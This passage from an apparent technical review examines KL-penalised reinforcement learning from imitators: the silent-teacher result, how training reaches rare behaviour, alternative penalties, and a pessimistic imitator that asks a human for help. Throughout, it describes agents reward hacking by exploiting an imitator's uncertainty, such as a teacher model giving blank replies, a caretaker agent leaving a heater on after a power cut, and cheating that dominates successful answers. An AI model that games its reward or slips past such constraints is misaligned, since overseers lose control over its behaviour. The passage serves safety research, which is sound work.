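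The probability could also be too high, even for a predictor that knows no more than Mixtral does, because training on trillions of words won't get every rare continuation right. The printed transcripts contain a possible sign of this error. Some text, including characters too unusual to display, follows a marker that normally ends a document. Mixtral's predictions at that point may have little to do with how teachers behave.

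A large set of real transcripts not used to train Mixtral could separate the two explanations. If Mixtral is calibrated, the probabilities it assigns to blank replies should add up, over the whole set, to about the number that occur. For a behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000, a researcher would need about 220,000 conversations to expect ten cases. Training larger models on the same text would be another test, because they should reduce misfit but can't supply information that the text lacks.

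Neither test would fully explain why continued silence incurs so small a penalty once it has begun. Text models tend to repeat earlier text, as Gumaan's tests with failed tool calls showed. A calibrated mixture would also predict more silence after five blank replies, because real transcripts with five blanks in a row probably contain a sixth. To distinguish inference from copying, a researcher could insert blank lines into an ordinary conversation and add a note that a software fault had deleted the teacher's words. A predictor that makes inferences about the teacher should then predict that she will speak, while one that copies the pattern should still predict a blank.

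*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) found that the base model's confidence was enough to locate most of the tokens where reinforcement learning had changed its predictions most. This leaves the question open, because low confidence can come from knowing too little about a writer or from ordinary variety in what writers say.

The remedy depends on the cause. Better training would help if the cause is misfit, and new data would help if it is ignorance. If the cause is copying, the developer could change how the base policy treats the agent's own words.

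### The comparison with adversarial examples

An online commenter on the paper compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier mislabels after alterations people barely notice. In both cases, a search maximises some function while staying close to something normal, which is the original picture for images and the base model, as measured by KL divergence, for the teacher.

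*ironing out the squiggles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the underlying worry that a judge that is almost always right on natural inputs may behave very differently on inputs that come from an enormous search. The silent teacher fits this only partly, because the classifier was not obviously wrong to call an empty reply neutral. Adding up the ratings caused the problem, because it made many neutral replies worth more than a few happy ones.

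The commenter suggested judging text at several scales, so that it has to look normal both token by token and in summary. "Teacher and student exchange blank lines for a page" is an odd summary, even though each blank line is a likely continuation of the previous ones. A commenter in another discussion, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, had a related intuition that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model can still write fine paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking.

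Summaries can't help if their probabilities come from the same base model. A summary depends only on the text, so by the same inequality as before, if the agent's full texts diverge from the base model's by at most 10 nats, its summaries do too. A second model could help if it learned directly from summaries of real conversations, because it might assign a low probability to a teacher staying silent for a whole page even if the token-by-token model doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the commenter acknowledged that an odd summary might not receive a low probability.

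Experience with images is discouraging. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines a classifier's judgements of the same picture at several resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it with methods adapted to its design. Its accuracy under attack was 11% on one set of images and 14% on another, compared with 62% and 48% in a standard test. The rule for combining the judgements had mainly made successful attacks harder to find. A search that accounts for the extra scales may likewise find text that looks normal at all of them.

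### Replications

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the silent-teacher experiment, on Mixtral or a newer model. Cohen's later paper with Ebtekar, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, studies a possible remedy.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related effect in a much simpler setting, where policies were trained with a KL penalty from eight randomly generated base models. The reward only marked outputs as valid or invalid. In all eight cases, nearly every output became valid, but the variety of outputs collapsed. However, the base models already produced valid outputs 25% to 42% of the time, so training didn't have to find anything rare.

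Repeating the original experiment would take fairly few resources. Cohen and colleagues published their code, and the seven runs took about 25 days on two A100 processors, although finding settings that worked took much more computing time.

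## Whether training reaches rare behaviour in practice

The theorem on new situations shows only that a high-value policy exists close to the imitator, and training may never find that policy. Developers usually train language models on-policy, so the model learns from its own responses. It generates several responses to each problem, a program or a second model scores them, and the optimiser raises the probability of those that scored above average. A behaviour that never appears in these responses gets no score, so the optimiser can't reinforce it directly.

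Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in a million per response. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that used 16 responses to each of 512 problems at every step, or 8,192 responses per step. The behaviour would have about a 0.8% chance of appearing at least once in a given step, and about an 81% chance over 200 steps, or about 1.6 million responses. But if the behaviour is possible only after a power cut, and only one problem in 512 involves a power cut, only about 3,200 of those responses could contain it, and the chance over 200 steps falls to about 0.3%. If the training problems include no power cuts, the chance is zero.

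As a behaviour gets rarer, the number of samples needed to find it grows much faster than the KL penalty for adopting it. Making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain takes a divergence of only 13.8 nats, but finding it takes about a million samples. At 69 nats, the theorem's limit when $\Delta$ is 100 bits, a direct search would take about $10^{30}$ samples.

### Ways round the limit

Training can reach a behaviour that never appears in the base policy's samples. It can start by reinforcing behaviour that earns slightly more reward than usual, and each new round of samples then comes from the updated policy.

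Suppose keeping the heater on all night now requires the agent to override a timer, silence an alarm and reset a fuse. The base policy gives each act a probability of 1 in 100 once the earlier ones are done, so the probability of all three is one in a million. If the reward arrives only after a full night of heat, a set of 8,192 samples will almost never include one that earns it. If overriding the timer already earns an extra hour of heat, about 82 of the samples will include that act, and training can make it common. About 1 in 100 of the new samples will then include the second act as well, and once that is common too, about 1 in 100 will include the third.

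Some behaviour varies by degrees and can drift gradually. Suppose the base policy turns the heater off at 10 p.m. on average, with a standard deviation of one hour. If the times are normally distributed, it leaves the heater on past 3 a.m. about once in 3.5 million nights. An optimiser that favours later times could keep the latest tenth of each batch and move the policy's average to match, without changing the spread. The average would move about 1.75 hours later each round and pass 3 a.m. in the third round. The silent teacher probably emerged in a similar way, since every blank reply left room for more replies and more reward.

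Training can also affect behaviour that no sample contains. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, analyse how an update based on one response $y$ to a problem $x$ changes the probability of another response $y'$ to a problem $x'$. For a small step of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\;\approx\;\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x').$$

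The advantage $A$ measures how much better $y$ scored than average. The product of the two gradients is positive when the same changes to the network's weights make both responses more likely. Rewarding an agent for overriding one timer could therefore make it more likely to override another that it has never encountered. Nguyen and colleagues use the formula to study the opposite effect, in which learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely.

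### Changing the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training would produce an exact line about life being like a box of chocolates when they varied the line's initial probability. To make the line more likely, they fine-tuned one version of each model on data that was 20% that line and 80% other film quotes. To make it less likely, they trained another version against the line. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only responses containing the whole line, with a deduction for length.

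The table shows how often each model produced the line before and after reinforcement learning, out of 10,000 samples:

| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Raised, before | Raised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

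All four lowered versions started at 0.00% and stayed there. Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose about twentyfold, although Clay and colleagues describe it as failing entirely. An increase that large would matter a great deal if the behaviour were harmful.

The lowest nonzero starting rate, 0.31%, is still about three times the 1 in 1,000 rate in the heater example. Finding no cases in 10,000 samples is compatible with any probability up to about 3 in 10,000, so the experiment can't distinguish a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability from an impossible one.

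Partial rewards made a large difference. When Clay and colleagues scored each response by how few edits it needed to match the target line, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single competition problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of 128 attempts. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. Also rewarding each of five intermediate results, as judged by a second language model, raised it to 92.2%.

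Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach behaviour with negligible support in the base model. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion, because the models that succeeded began at about 0.5% and 3.9%. On the competition problem, the lowered version never reached the correct answer, even with partial credit, though its average reward rose to about 0.6 because it relearned some of the intermediate steps. Training against an answer may also create an obstacle that wouldn't exist for a behaviour missing from the data.

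Random rewards are a poor substitute for partial rewards. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model OLMo 3 with random rewards. When the training used 100 maths problems, the model's predictions became slightly more certain, and its accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 86% to about 32%. When it used 10,000 varied prompts, the predictions eventually spread out and the model's scores on all three tests collapsed. Spreading out the predictions makes some rare responses more likely, but it also destroys the ability the model needs to produce a complicated one.

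### How strongly training reinforces a rare response

Nguyen and colleagues argue that on-policy training gives unlikely responses little reinforcement even when they are correct. The average update for a response is proportional to its probability. The network computes a raw score for each response, called a logit, and converts it into a probability. If a response with probability $p$ earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the gradient of expected reward with respect to that response's logit is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and about one millionth when $p$ is one in a million.

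This average is small because the response seldom appears, but the update can be large when it does. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of responses to each problem and sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 or 1, a lone success among 16 responses has an advantage of about 3.9, while each success has an advantage of 1 if half the group succeeds. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal.

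Clipping then limits how fast the rare response can become more likely. Once a rewarded token's probability has risen by a set proportion since the model generated the sample, raising it further does not increase the objective. With the usual limit of 20%, that point is 1.2% for a token that started at 1% and 60% for one that started at 50%. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, sets the upper limit at 28%. If every rise stopped at the limit, a token would need 72 rounds to climb from one in a million to one half with the 20% limit, and 54 with the 28% limit. It would also have to appear in the samples in every round.

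Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of these two limits. The higher limit changed the model's predictions at more positions. It more often promoted tokens to which the base model had given very low probability, and more often overturned the base model's confident predictions. A developer who raises the limit to help a model explore therefore also makes rare behaviour easier to reach.

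### Which tokens change

Meng and colleagues' main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with a more conservative recipe called SimpleRL. They compared the base and trained models' predictions at every token of the trained models' solutions to competition problems. The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

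At positions where the base and trained models' predictions differed substantially, the DAPO model's most likely token had a probability below 1% under the base model only about 5% of the time. For SimpleRL, the share was nearly zero. The trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

A small number of these choices accounts for much of the improvement. Meng and colleagues let the base model write the solutions but replaced an average of 38 tokens with SimpleRL's choices. This raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from about 8% to SimpleRL's own level of over 25%. Matching the DAPO model's 44% took about 280 replacements. Putting similarly few base-model tokens into the trained models' solutions removed the gains.

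A response can be very unlikely even when each of its tokens is fairly likely. If the base model gave each of 280 decisive tokens a probability of 30%, it would make all those choices about once in $10^{146}$ attempts. Many different responses can solve the same problem, so the probability of solving it is much higher than that of any one solution. But a study of single tokens can't show how likely the trained model's overall behaviour was under the base model.

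An agent that exploited the imitator could also produce this pattern of changes, because after the power cut only the first night's act is unlikely under the imitator and all the later ones are likely. Such a switch should be among the 5% of strongly changed positions with low base probabilities. Meng and colleagues suggest that promoting these unlikely tokens may matter for the gains in reasoning, but they did not study harmful behaviour. Their sampling settings also dropped the less likely tokens at each position, so the solutions would probably omit anything the trained models do only occasionally.

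### Sharpening or new behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new or only makes existing behaviour more reliable. The dispute is often about pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. According to Clay and colleagues' summary, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that trained models do better than their base models when $k$ is small, but that the base models catch up as $k$ grows.

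Training can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its chance of solving a problem over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 25.5% to about 48%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from about 96% to 61%.

Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in their training runs. After about 300 steps, pass@256 fell below the base model's level, while average accuracy kept improving. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the Minerva maths benchmark, single-attempt accuracy rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

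They argue that the usual KL penalty can't prevent this loss, because it barely increases when the new policy abandons some of the base policy's behaviour. They instead reverse the divergence and train only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong. This raised pass@256 to 71.7% on the same benchmark. The reversed penalty suits maths, but it would be a poor safety constraint. If a policy copied the base policy in 90% of its responses and did something the base policy never does in the other 10%, the divergence would be only about 0.1 nats.

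In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a small model had learned before reinforcement learning. The model did arithmetic in an 11-element number system with scrambled symbols. In some problems, it had to find the result of a series of steps. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. It could work forwards from the start or backwards from the result, and each method suited one type of problem.

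Models that had seen only one method improved on the type of problem that method suited, but reached overall accuracies of only about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards) on harder problems. Models that had seen both methods, assigned at random, reached at least 95% on both types because they learned which method to use for each problem. No run produced a new method. The earlier fine-tuning had probably made the missing method extremely unlikely, so the experiment doesn't show how rare a method can be before training fails to find it.

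The training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Raising a method's probability from 50% to 100% adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence, which gives a penalty of about 0.035, while the choice of method could decide whether a response earned a full point. The penalty therefore did little to stop the optimiser from selecting between two methods that the base policy already used. An optimiser that exploits an imitator makes a similar selection, but the option it selects is much less likely at the start.

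Training can therefore exploit the imitator without producing anything new, if it can raise a response's probability from 1 in 1,000 to near-certainty. The sharpening results suggest that training often moves towards responses the base model already favours, which gives some protection against rarer ones.

Deliberate exploration could weaken that protection. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) added a bonus for responses whose internal representations differ from those of the other responses in the group. In an idealised group of 16 where 15 responses have the same representation and one is entirely different, the different one gets a bonus near 1 and the others about 0.07 each. The optimiser still can't reward an unusual response until it has sampled one, but the bonus then makes further unusual responses more likely in later rounds.

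On problems from the 2024 competition, a model trained with this bonus did as well in 80 attempts as an ordinary GRPO model in 256. Its responses to another set of maths problems were less likely under the base model, whereas ordinary GRPO made responses more likely. A program can check whether an unusual maths answer is right. Tuyls and colleagues leave open how to encourage exploration without encouraging reward hacking when no such check exists.

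None of these studies measures a base model's epistemic uncertainty about a demonstrator. A film quote can be unlikely because people rarely write it, and a proof step can be unlikely because the model is bad at maths. Clay and colleagues' method could be adapted to test this. A researcher could fine-tune a model on a fictional caretaker's records with every power cut removed, then test whether the model's uncertainty about her first power cut persists from one night to the next. The researcher could then reward leaving the heater on, using reinforcement learning, to see whether training exploits that uncertainty.

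### Training without the penalty

Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ in whether they use the KL penalty. DAPO drops it, and *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work with automatically checked rewards often sets its coefficient to zero. *GUI-Libra* keeps the penalty, however, as do Krishnamurthy and colleagues. The penalty also remains common in RLHF, although the recipes for the strongest models are mostly undisclosed.

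Cohen and colleagues' criticism of the penalty doesn't apply to training without one, but the developer loses whatever restraint the penalty provided. On-policy training may also provide some restraint. The DAPO model was trained without a penalty, yet its predictions barely changed at most positions. Ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions changed the same base model's predictions much more widely. *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues, also reports that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples.

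An idealised case shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer keeps only the base model's successful responses and fits a new model to them perfectly. If the base model succeeds with probability $p$, the new model diverges from the base model by $\ln(1/p)$, the smallest divergence possible for a model that always succeeds. At a success rate of 8%, this is about 2.5 nats per response.

The new model also keeps the base model's proportions among successful responses. If honest solutions are common, cheating is rare, and both earn the same reward, cheating stays rare. But suppose the base model solves a hard problem honestly once in 100,000 attempts and cheats successfully once in 1,000. About 99% of its successes are then cheating, so the new model cheats about 99% of the time, even though no model that always succeeds is closer to the base model. Staying close to the base model therefore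 doesn't prevent unwanted behaviour when that behaviour is the most likely way to earn the reward.

### The case for the penalty in computer-using agents

Yang and colleagues argue for keeping the penalty when an agent learns to operate phones and websites from recorded demonstrations. Each recording shows one correct action per screen, although others may work equally well. Training rewards the agent only for matching the recorded action, so a high reward reliably indicates a good action, but the agent may also get a low reward for a good action that differs from the recorded one.

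They prove a lower limit on the agent's chance of completing a task of $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;1-H\,C(\pi)\,\big(1-M(\pi)-\bar\eta(\pi)\big).$$

Here $M$ is how often the agent matches the demonstrations, and $\bar\eta$ is how often it takes a different but valid action, both averaged over the recorded screens. $C$ is the largest ratio, across all screens, of how often the agent visits a screen to how often the demonstrations do. Suppose a task has 10 steps, $M$ is 95% and $\bar\eta$ is 4%. The agent is then guaranteed to complete the task at least 90% of the time if $C$ is 1, but only at least 50% of the time if $C$ is 5.

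The penalty's base policy is an imitator trained on the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues show that if the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ nats at every screen, $C$ can exceed the imitator's own value by at most $H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the rarest recorded screen's share of the data. This bound is very loose. With 10 steps, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\rho=0.1\%$, $C$ could increase by about 1,400, which would leave no useful guarantee for the agent in the example.

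Their experiments support this more directly. They report that the penalty made scores on recorded screens a better predictor of success on real tasks. The full training recipe, which also included better data and other changes, improved their 4B and 8B models by 15.6% and 12.2% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use.

The theorem assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the demonstrations. On familiar screens, the penalty keeps the agent close to behaviour that the imitator has evidence for. The assumption fails in a new situation, such as the first power cut, where the imitator has the least evidence about what the demonstrator would do.

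## Stricter penalties, pessimistic imitation and asking for help

After a power cut, an optimiser can leave the heater on for a hundred nights and diverge from the imitator by only 6.9 nats. A developer could try to prevent this by keeping the same imitator but measuring divergence from it differently.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of runs. It is easier to interpret than KL divergence because, under a limit of 0.05, no outcome's probability can change by more than five percentage points.

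Cohen and colleagues prove that such a limit would be a poor safety measure even if the base policy were the caretaker herself. Under the limit, the policy with the highest expected reward makes an act more likely than the base policy does only if the act is optimal, meaning that it is the first step of a plan with the highest possible expected reward. If the best policy made some other act more likely, then some run beginning with that act would also be more likely. Moving a little of that run's probability to a run that is optimal throughout would raise the expected reward. It wouldn't increase the distance from the base policy, because taking probability from the first run brings the policy closer, and adding it to the second moves the policy away by no more than the same amount. The original policy therefore couldn't have been the best.

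Under a limit on total variation distance, the optimal acts are the ones the designers feared when they added the limit. The careful caretaker accidentally leaves the heater on for all hundred nights with a probability of 1 in $10^{900}$. A limit of 0.05 lets the optimiser raise that to 5%, because a rise from zero to 5% adds the same total variation distance as a rise from 50% to 55%. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from hers is about 103 nats, and it would be infinite if she never had accidents.

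### Chi-squared penalties and quantilizers

The chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL divergence, because it averages the ratio of the two policies' probabilities instead of the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\xi(\tau)}\right]-1.$$

The always-on policy has a chi-squared divergence of 999 from the imitator. With a KL penalty and a coefficient of 0.1, a total gain of 0.69 was enough for the best policy to leave the heater on half the time. With the same coefficient on the chi-squared divergence, that gain raises the probability from 0.1% to only 0.4%, and reaching 50% takes a gain of about 100. At an extra 0.01 per night, that would take 27 years instead of 69 nights. (A developer might well choose a smaller coefficient for chi-squared, which would narrow the gap.)

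A longer run still doesn't increase the penalty. By the dominance bound, a hypothesis with posterior weight $w$ assigns any run at most $1/w$ times the probability that the mixture assigns it. A policy that follows the hypothesis therefore has a chi-squared divergence of at most $1/w-1$, however long the run. If the base policy instead had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of the behaviour each night, the divergence for a hundred nights would be about $10^{300}$.

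How much protection this gives depends on the weight. A switching program with 100 extra bits, as in the theorem on new situations, could have a chi-squared divergence of around $10^{30}$, which no realistic reward would offset. A simple bad habit with a weight of 1 in 1,000 incurs a much smaller penalty. The penalty is just as severe for rare acts that the designers would welcome, such as a correct proof that the base model finds once in a million attempts.

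In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted, so it reflects where the actions lead as well as the actions themselves. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty.

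In experiments on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalties on occupancy measures led to higher true reward than penalties on action probabilities in every setting. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties and often achieved higher true reward.

These results address errors in the reward, not the base policy's ignorance. The ceiling of $1/w$ still applies, because a mixture's occupancy measure is the weighted average of its hypotheses' occupancy measures. Rare situations also add little to the divergence. Suppose the first night after a power cut makes up one ten-thousandth of the agent's time, and the agent changes its behaviour only on those nights. Raising the probability of leaving the heater on from 0.1% to 100% then gives a chi-squared divergence of only about 0.1. A value that small is reasonable if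 the worst result is a large bill, but not if one night can burn the building down. Cohen and colleagues avoid this averaging by measuring the KL divergence under whichever observations make it largest.

A quantilizer, which Taylor studied in 2016, limits the ratio directly. It ranks the base policy's runs by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, so no run can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, however high its reward. With $q$ at 1%, a quantilizer based on the imitator would leave the heater on for all hundred nights with a probability of 10%, and with $q$ at 0.1% it would always do so. Runs that are rare under the base policy stay fairly rare, but the limit is relative to their probability under the imitator, not under the caretaker.

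### Ignoring the agent's own acts

All these penalties apply only once because the imitator treats the agent's acts as evidence about the caretaker. Holding its weights constant would make the penalties recur every night.

However, fixed weights have a serious drawback. Suppose the agent also writes notes to the tenants, and the imitator assigns equal probability to the caretaker writing only in English and only in French. After the first word, an ordinary imitator would predict only that word's language. An imitator with fixed weights would give even odds to each language at every word. Writing a hundred words in one language would then add 69 nats of divergence, while switching between the languages at random would add none, so the penalty would favour mixed-language notes that the caretaker would never write.

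A language model doesn't have separate weights that a developer could hold fixed, because it predicts each word from all the text so far, including its own output. An imitator that never learns from the agent's acts needs another way to adapt to a new situation, such as watching what the caretaker does in it.

### Averages, geometric means and minimums

A developer could also change how the imitator combines its hypotheses. Suppose three hypotheses have equal weight. One gives an act a probability of 0.1, and each of the others gives it one in a million. The table shows three ways to combine them, with the divergence of a policy that is certain to perform the act:

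| Rule | Combined probability | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 30 | 3.4 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 21,500 | 10.0 |
| Minimum | 1 in a million | 13.8 |

The average of the three probabilities is the Bayesian mixture, and one permissive hypothesis is enough to make it permissive. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, so its divergence is the average of the divergences from the three hypotheses, which are 2.3, 13.8 and 13.8 nats.

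With the geometric mean, the penalty for diverging from the trusted policy is scaled by that policy's weight. Suppose the imitator were badly mistaken about the caretaker, and gave "careful" a weight of 0.001 and "careful until a power cut" a weight of 0.999. The always-on run would then diverge from the geometric mean by only 2.1 nats, although it diverges from the careful caretaker by 2,072. Its divergence from the minimum would still be 2,072 nats, because the minimum doesn't depend on the weights.

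Ignoring the weights completely would make the imitator useless. For any act, a mixture over all computer programs contains some program that gives that act zero probability, so the minimum over all programs would be zero for every act. The imitator therefore has to take the minimum over only the hypotheses that are still plausible.

### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, developed an imitator that works this way. It ranks the hypotheses from the highest posterior weight to the lowest, as $\nu_1, \nu_2$ and so on. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of all the hypotheses down to and including it:

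$$\mathcal{M}^\alpha=\Big\{\nu_n:\; w(\nu_n\mid x_{<t})\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_{m\le n}w(\nu_m\mid x_{<t})\Big\}.$$

The pessimistic imitator gives each act the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid x_{<t})=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\alpha}\nu(a\mid x_{<t}).$$

When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. In the example with three hypotheses, all three are plausible if $\alpha$ is at most 1/3. The imitator then performs the act with probability one in a million, refrains with probability 0.9, and asks for help about 10% of the time.

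For the heater, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.0005, so both hypotheses are plausible. They agree on every night before the power cut, so the imitator turns the heater off without asking. On the first night after the cut, "careful" assigns a probability of one in a billion to leaving the heater on, and "careful until a power cut" assigns zero to turning it off. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, which leaves almost all the probability for asking the caretaker, so it asks. She turns the heater off, which reduces the weight of "careful until a power cut" to zero. From the second night on, the imitator turns the heater off by itself.

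With $\alpha$ at 0.01, "careful until a power cut" is no longer plausible, and the imitator turns the heater off on the first night without asking, which happens to be right. But if the caretaker would leave the heater on after a power cut to stop the pipes from freezing, the imitator would be wrong every night. It would never correct this mistake, because it learns only from her acts and would never request one.

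Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy for reinforcement learning. They describe this as replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### A limit at least as strict as the trusted policy's

The main guarantee has a very short proof. Let $\mu$ be the trusted policy, and suppose it is one of the plausible hypotheses at every step. The minimum over a set can't exceed any member of the set, so $\nu_\alpha(a\mid x_{<t})\le\mu(a\mid x_{<t})$ for every act. Replacing $\mu$ with $\nu_\alpha$ in the KL divergence puts a smaller number in the denominator, so

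$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the caretaker, even though the developer has no exact description of her behaviour. If she would never perform an act, the imitator and every policy at a finite divergence from it give that act zero probability. Neither this nor the 10-nat limit is guaranteed with an ordinary imitator.

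In the heater example with $\alpha$ at 0.0005, leaving the heater on now adds 20.7 nats every night, or 2,072 over a hundred nights, the same as the divergence from the caretaker herself. This depends on the 2021 method's rule of updating the weights only on acts the demonstrator chose. If the weights also responded to the optimiser's acts, one night with the heater on would reduce the weight of "careful" to about one in a million. That hypothesis would drop out of the plausible set, and the optimiser could then leave the heater on every night with almost no further divergence. The definition in Cohen and colleagues' 2024 paper computes the weights from the whole history, so anyone implementing it would need to add the 2021 rule.

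There may also be no ordinary policy close to the pessimistic imitator. On the first night after the power cut, turning the heater off diverges infinitely from the imitator, and leaving it on diverges by 20.7 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimiser decline to act, ideally by handing the decision to a human. They suggest that giving unfinished runs a utility of zero would encourage the optimiser to act whenever the limit allows.

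### Keeping the true hypothesis in the set

The guarantee fails if the trusted policy drops out of the plausible set. Its weight can fall when the caretaker happens to do several things that were unlikely for her, but it rarely falls far. When she performs an act $a$, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of $\mu$ by $\mu(a)/\xi(a)$, where $\xi$ is the mixture, so it multiplies the *inverse* of the weight by $\xi(a)/\mu(a)$. Averaged over what she does, that factor is

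$$\sum_{a:\,\mu(a)>0}\mu(a)\,\frac{\xi(a)}{\mu(a)}=\sum_{a:\,\mu(a)>0}\xi(a)\;\le\;1,$$

so the inverse weight never rises on average.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the inverse of $\mu$'s weight to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever rises a hundredfold is at most 1%, because otherwise an investor could make money on average by buying the stock and selling it after the rise. There is therefore at least a 99% chance that the weight of $\mu$ never falls below a hundredth of its prior value.

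Any hypothesis with a weight of at least $\alpha$ is plausible, since the weights add up to 1. If $\mu$ has prior weight $w(\mu)$, it stays in the set of plausible hypotheses for the agent's whole lifetime with a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w(\mu)$. For example, if the prior weight is one in a million, setting $\alpha$ just below one in 100 million makes this probability at least 99%.

### How often the imitator asks

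A small $\alpha$ makes more hypotheses plausible, so the imitator asks more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become less frequent over time. With $\theta_t$ for the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ for the number of possible acts,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w(\mu)}+12\right).$$

The imitator can keep asking for help forever even if the sum of its cubed probabilities of asking is finite. If it asked on night $t$ with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time. It would ask about 199 times in the first 10,000 nights and would never stop completely, though the chance of asking would have fallen to 1% by night 10,000.

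The bound is far too loose for planning. In the example of the travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, with 531,441 hypotheses, 17 possible acts and $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$, it comes to about $2\times10^{50}$. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated this example in 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run. Clients needed a restaurant at about three steps in eight, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations. A client would quit if the recommendations looked a hundred times more likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own, but no client quit in any of the runs.

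The simulation also shows this caution. After 1,000 steps, the plausible hypotheses assigned one combination of features for one client probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

This caution keeps rare events rare even without an optimiser. Each act's total probability is the imitator's own probability for it, plus the product of the chance of asking and the caretaker's probability for the act. Neither part can exceed the caretaker's probability, so the total is at most double hers. Over a hundred nights, the always-on run can become at most $2^{100}$ times as likely, which still leaves it at about 1 in $10^{870}$. Doubling at every step gives no useful limit over a long lifetime, so Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a different theorem for long lifetimes. It also shows that very unlikely events stay unlikely, but its limit falls only slowly as the event becomes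 rarer.

### Obstacles to building one

The theorems require the true policy to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many real settings. The theorems also require $\alpha$ to be well below the true policy's prior weight. Nobody knows that weight, and the paper gives no general guidance on estimating it.

Watching the demonstrator for a while before acting would usually raise the weight of the true policy and allow a larger $\alpha$. This helps least when many hypotheses agree with the true one almost everywhere and differ from it only on isolated occasions, as hypotheses about the first power cut do.

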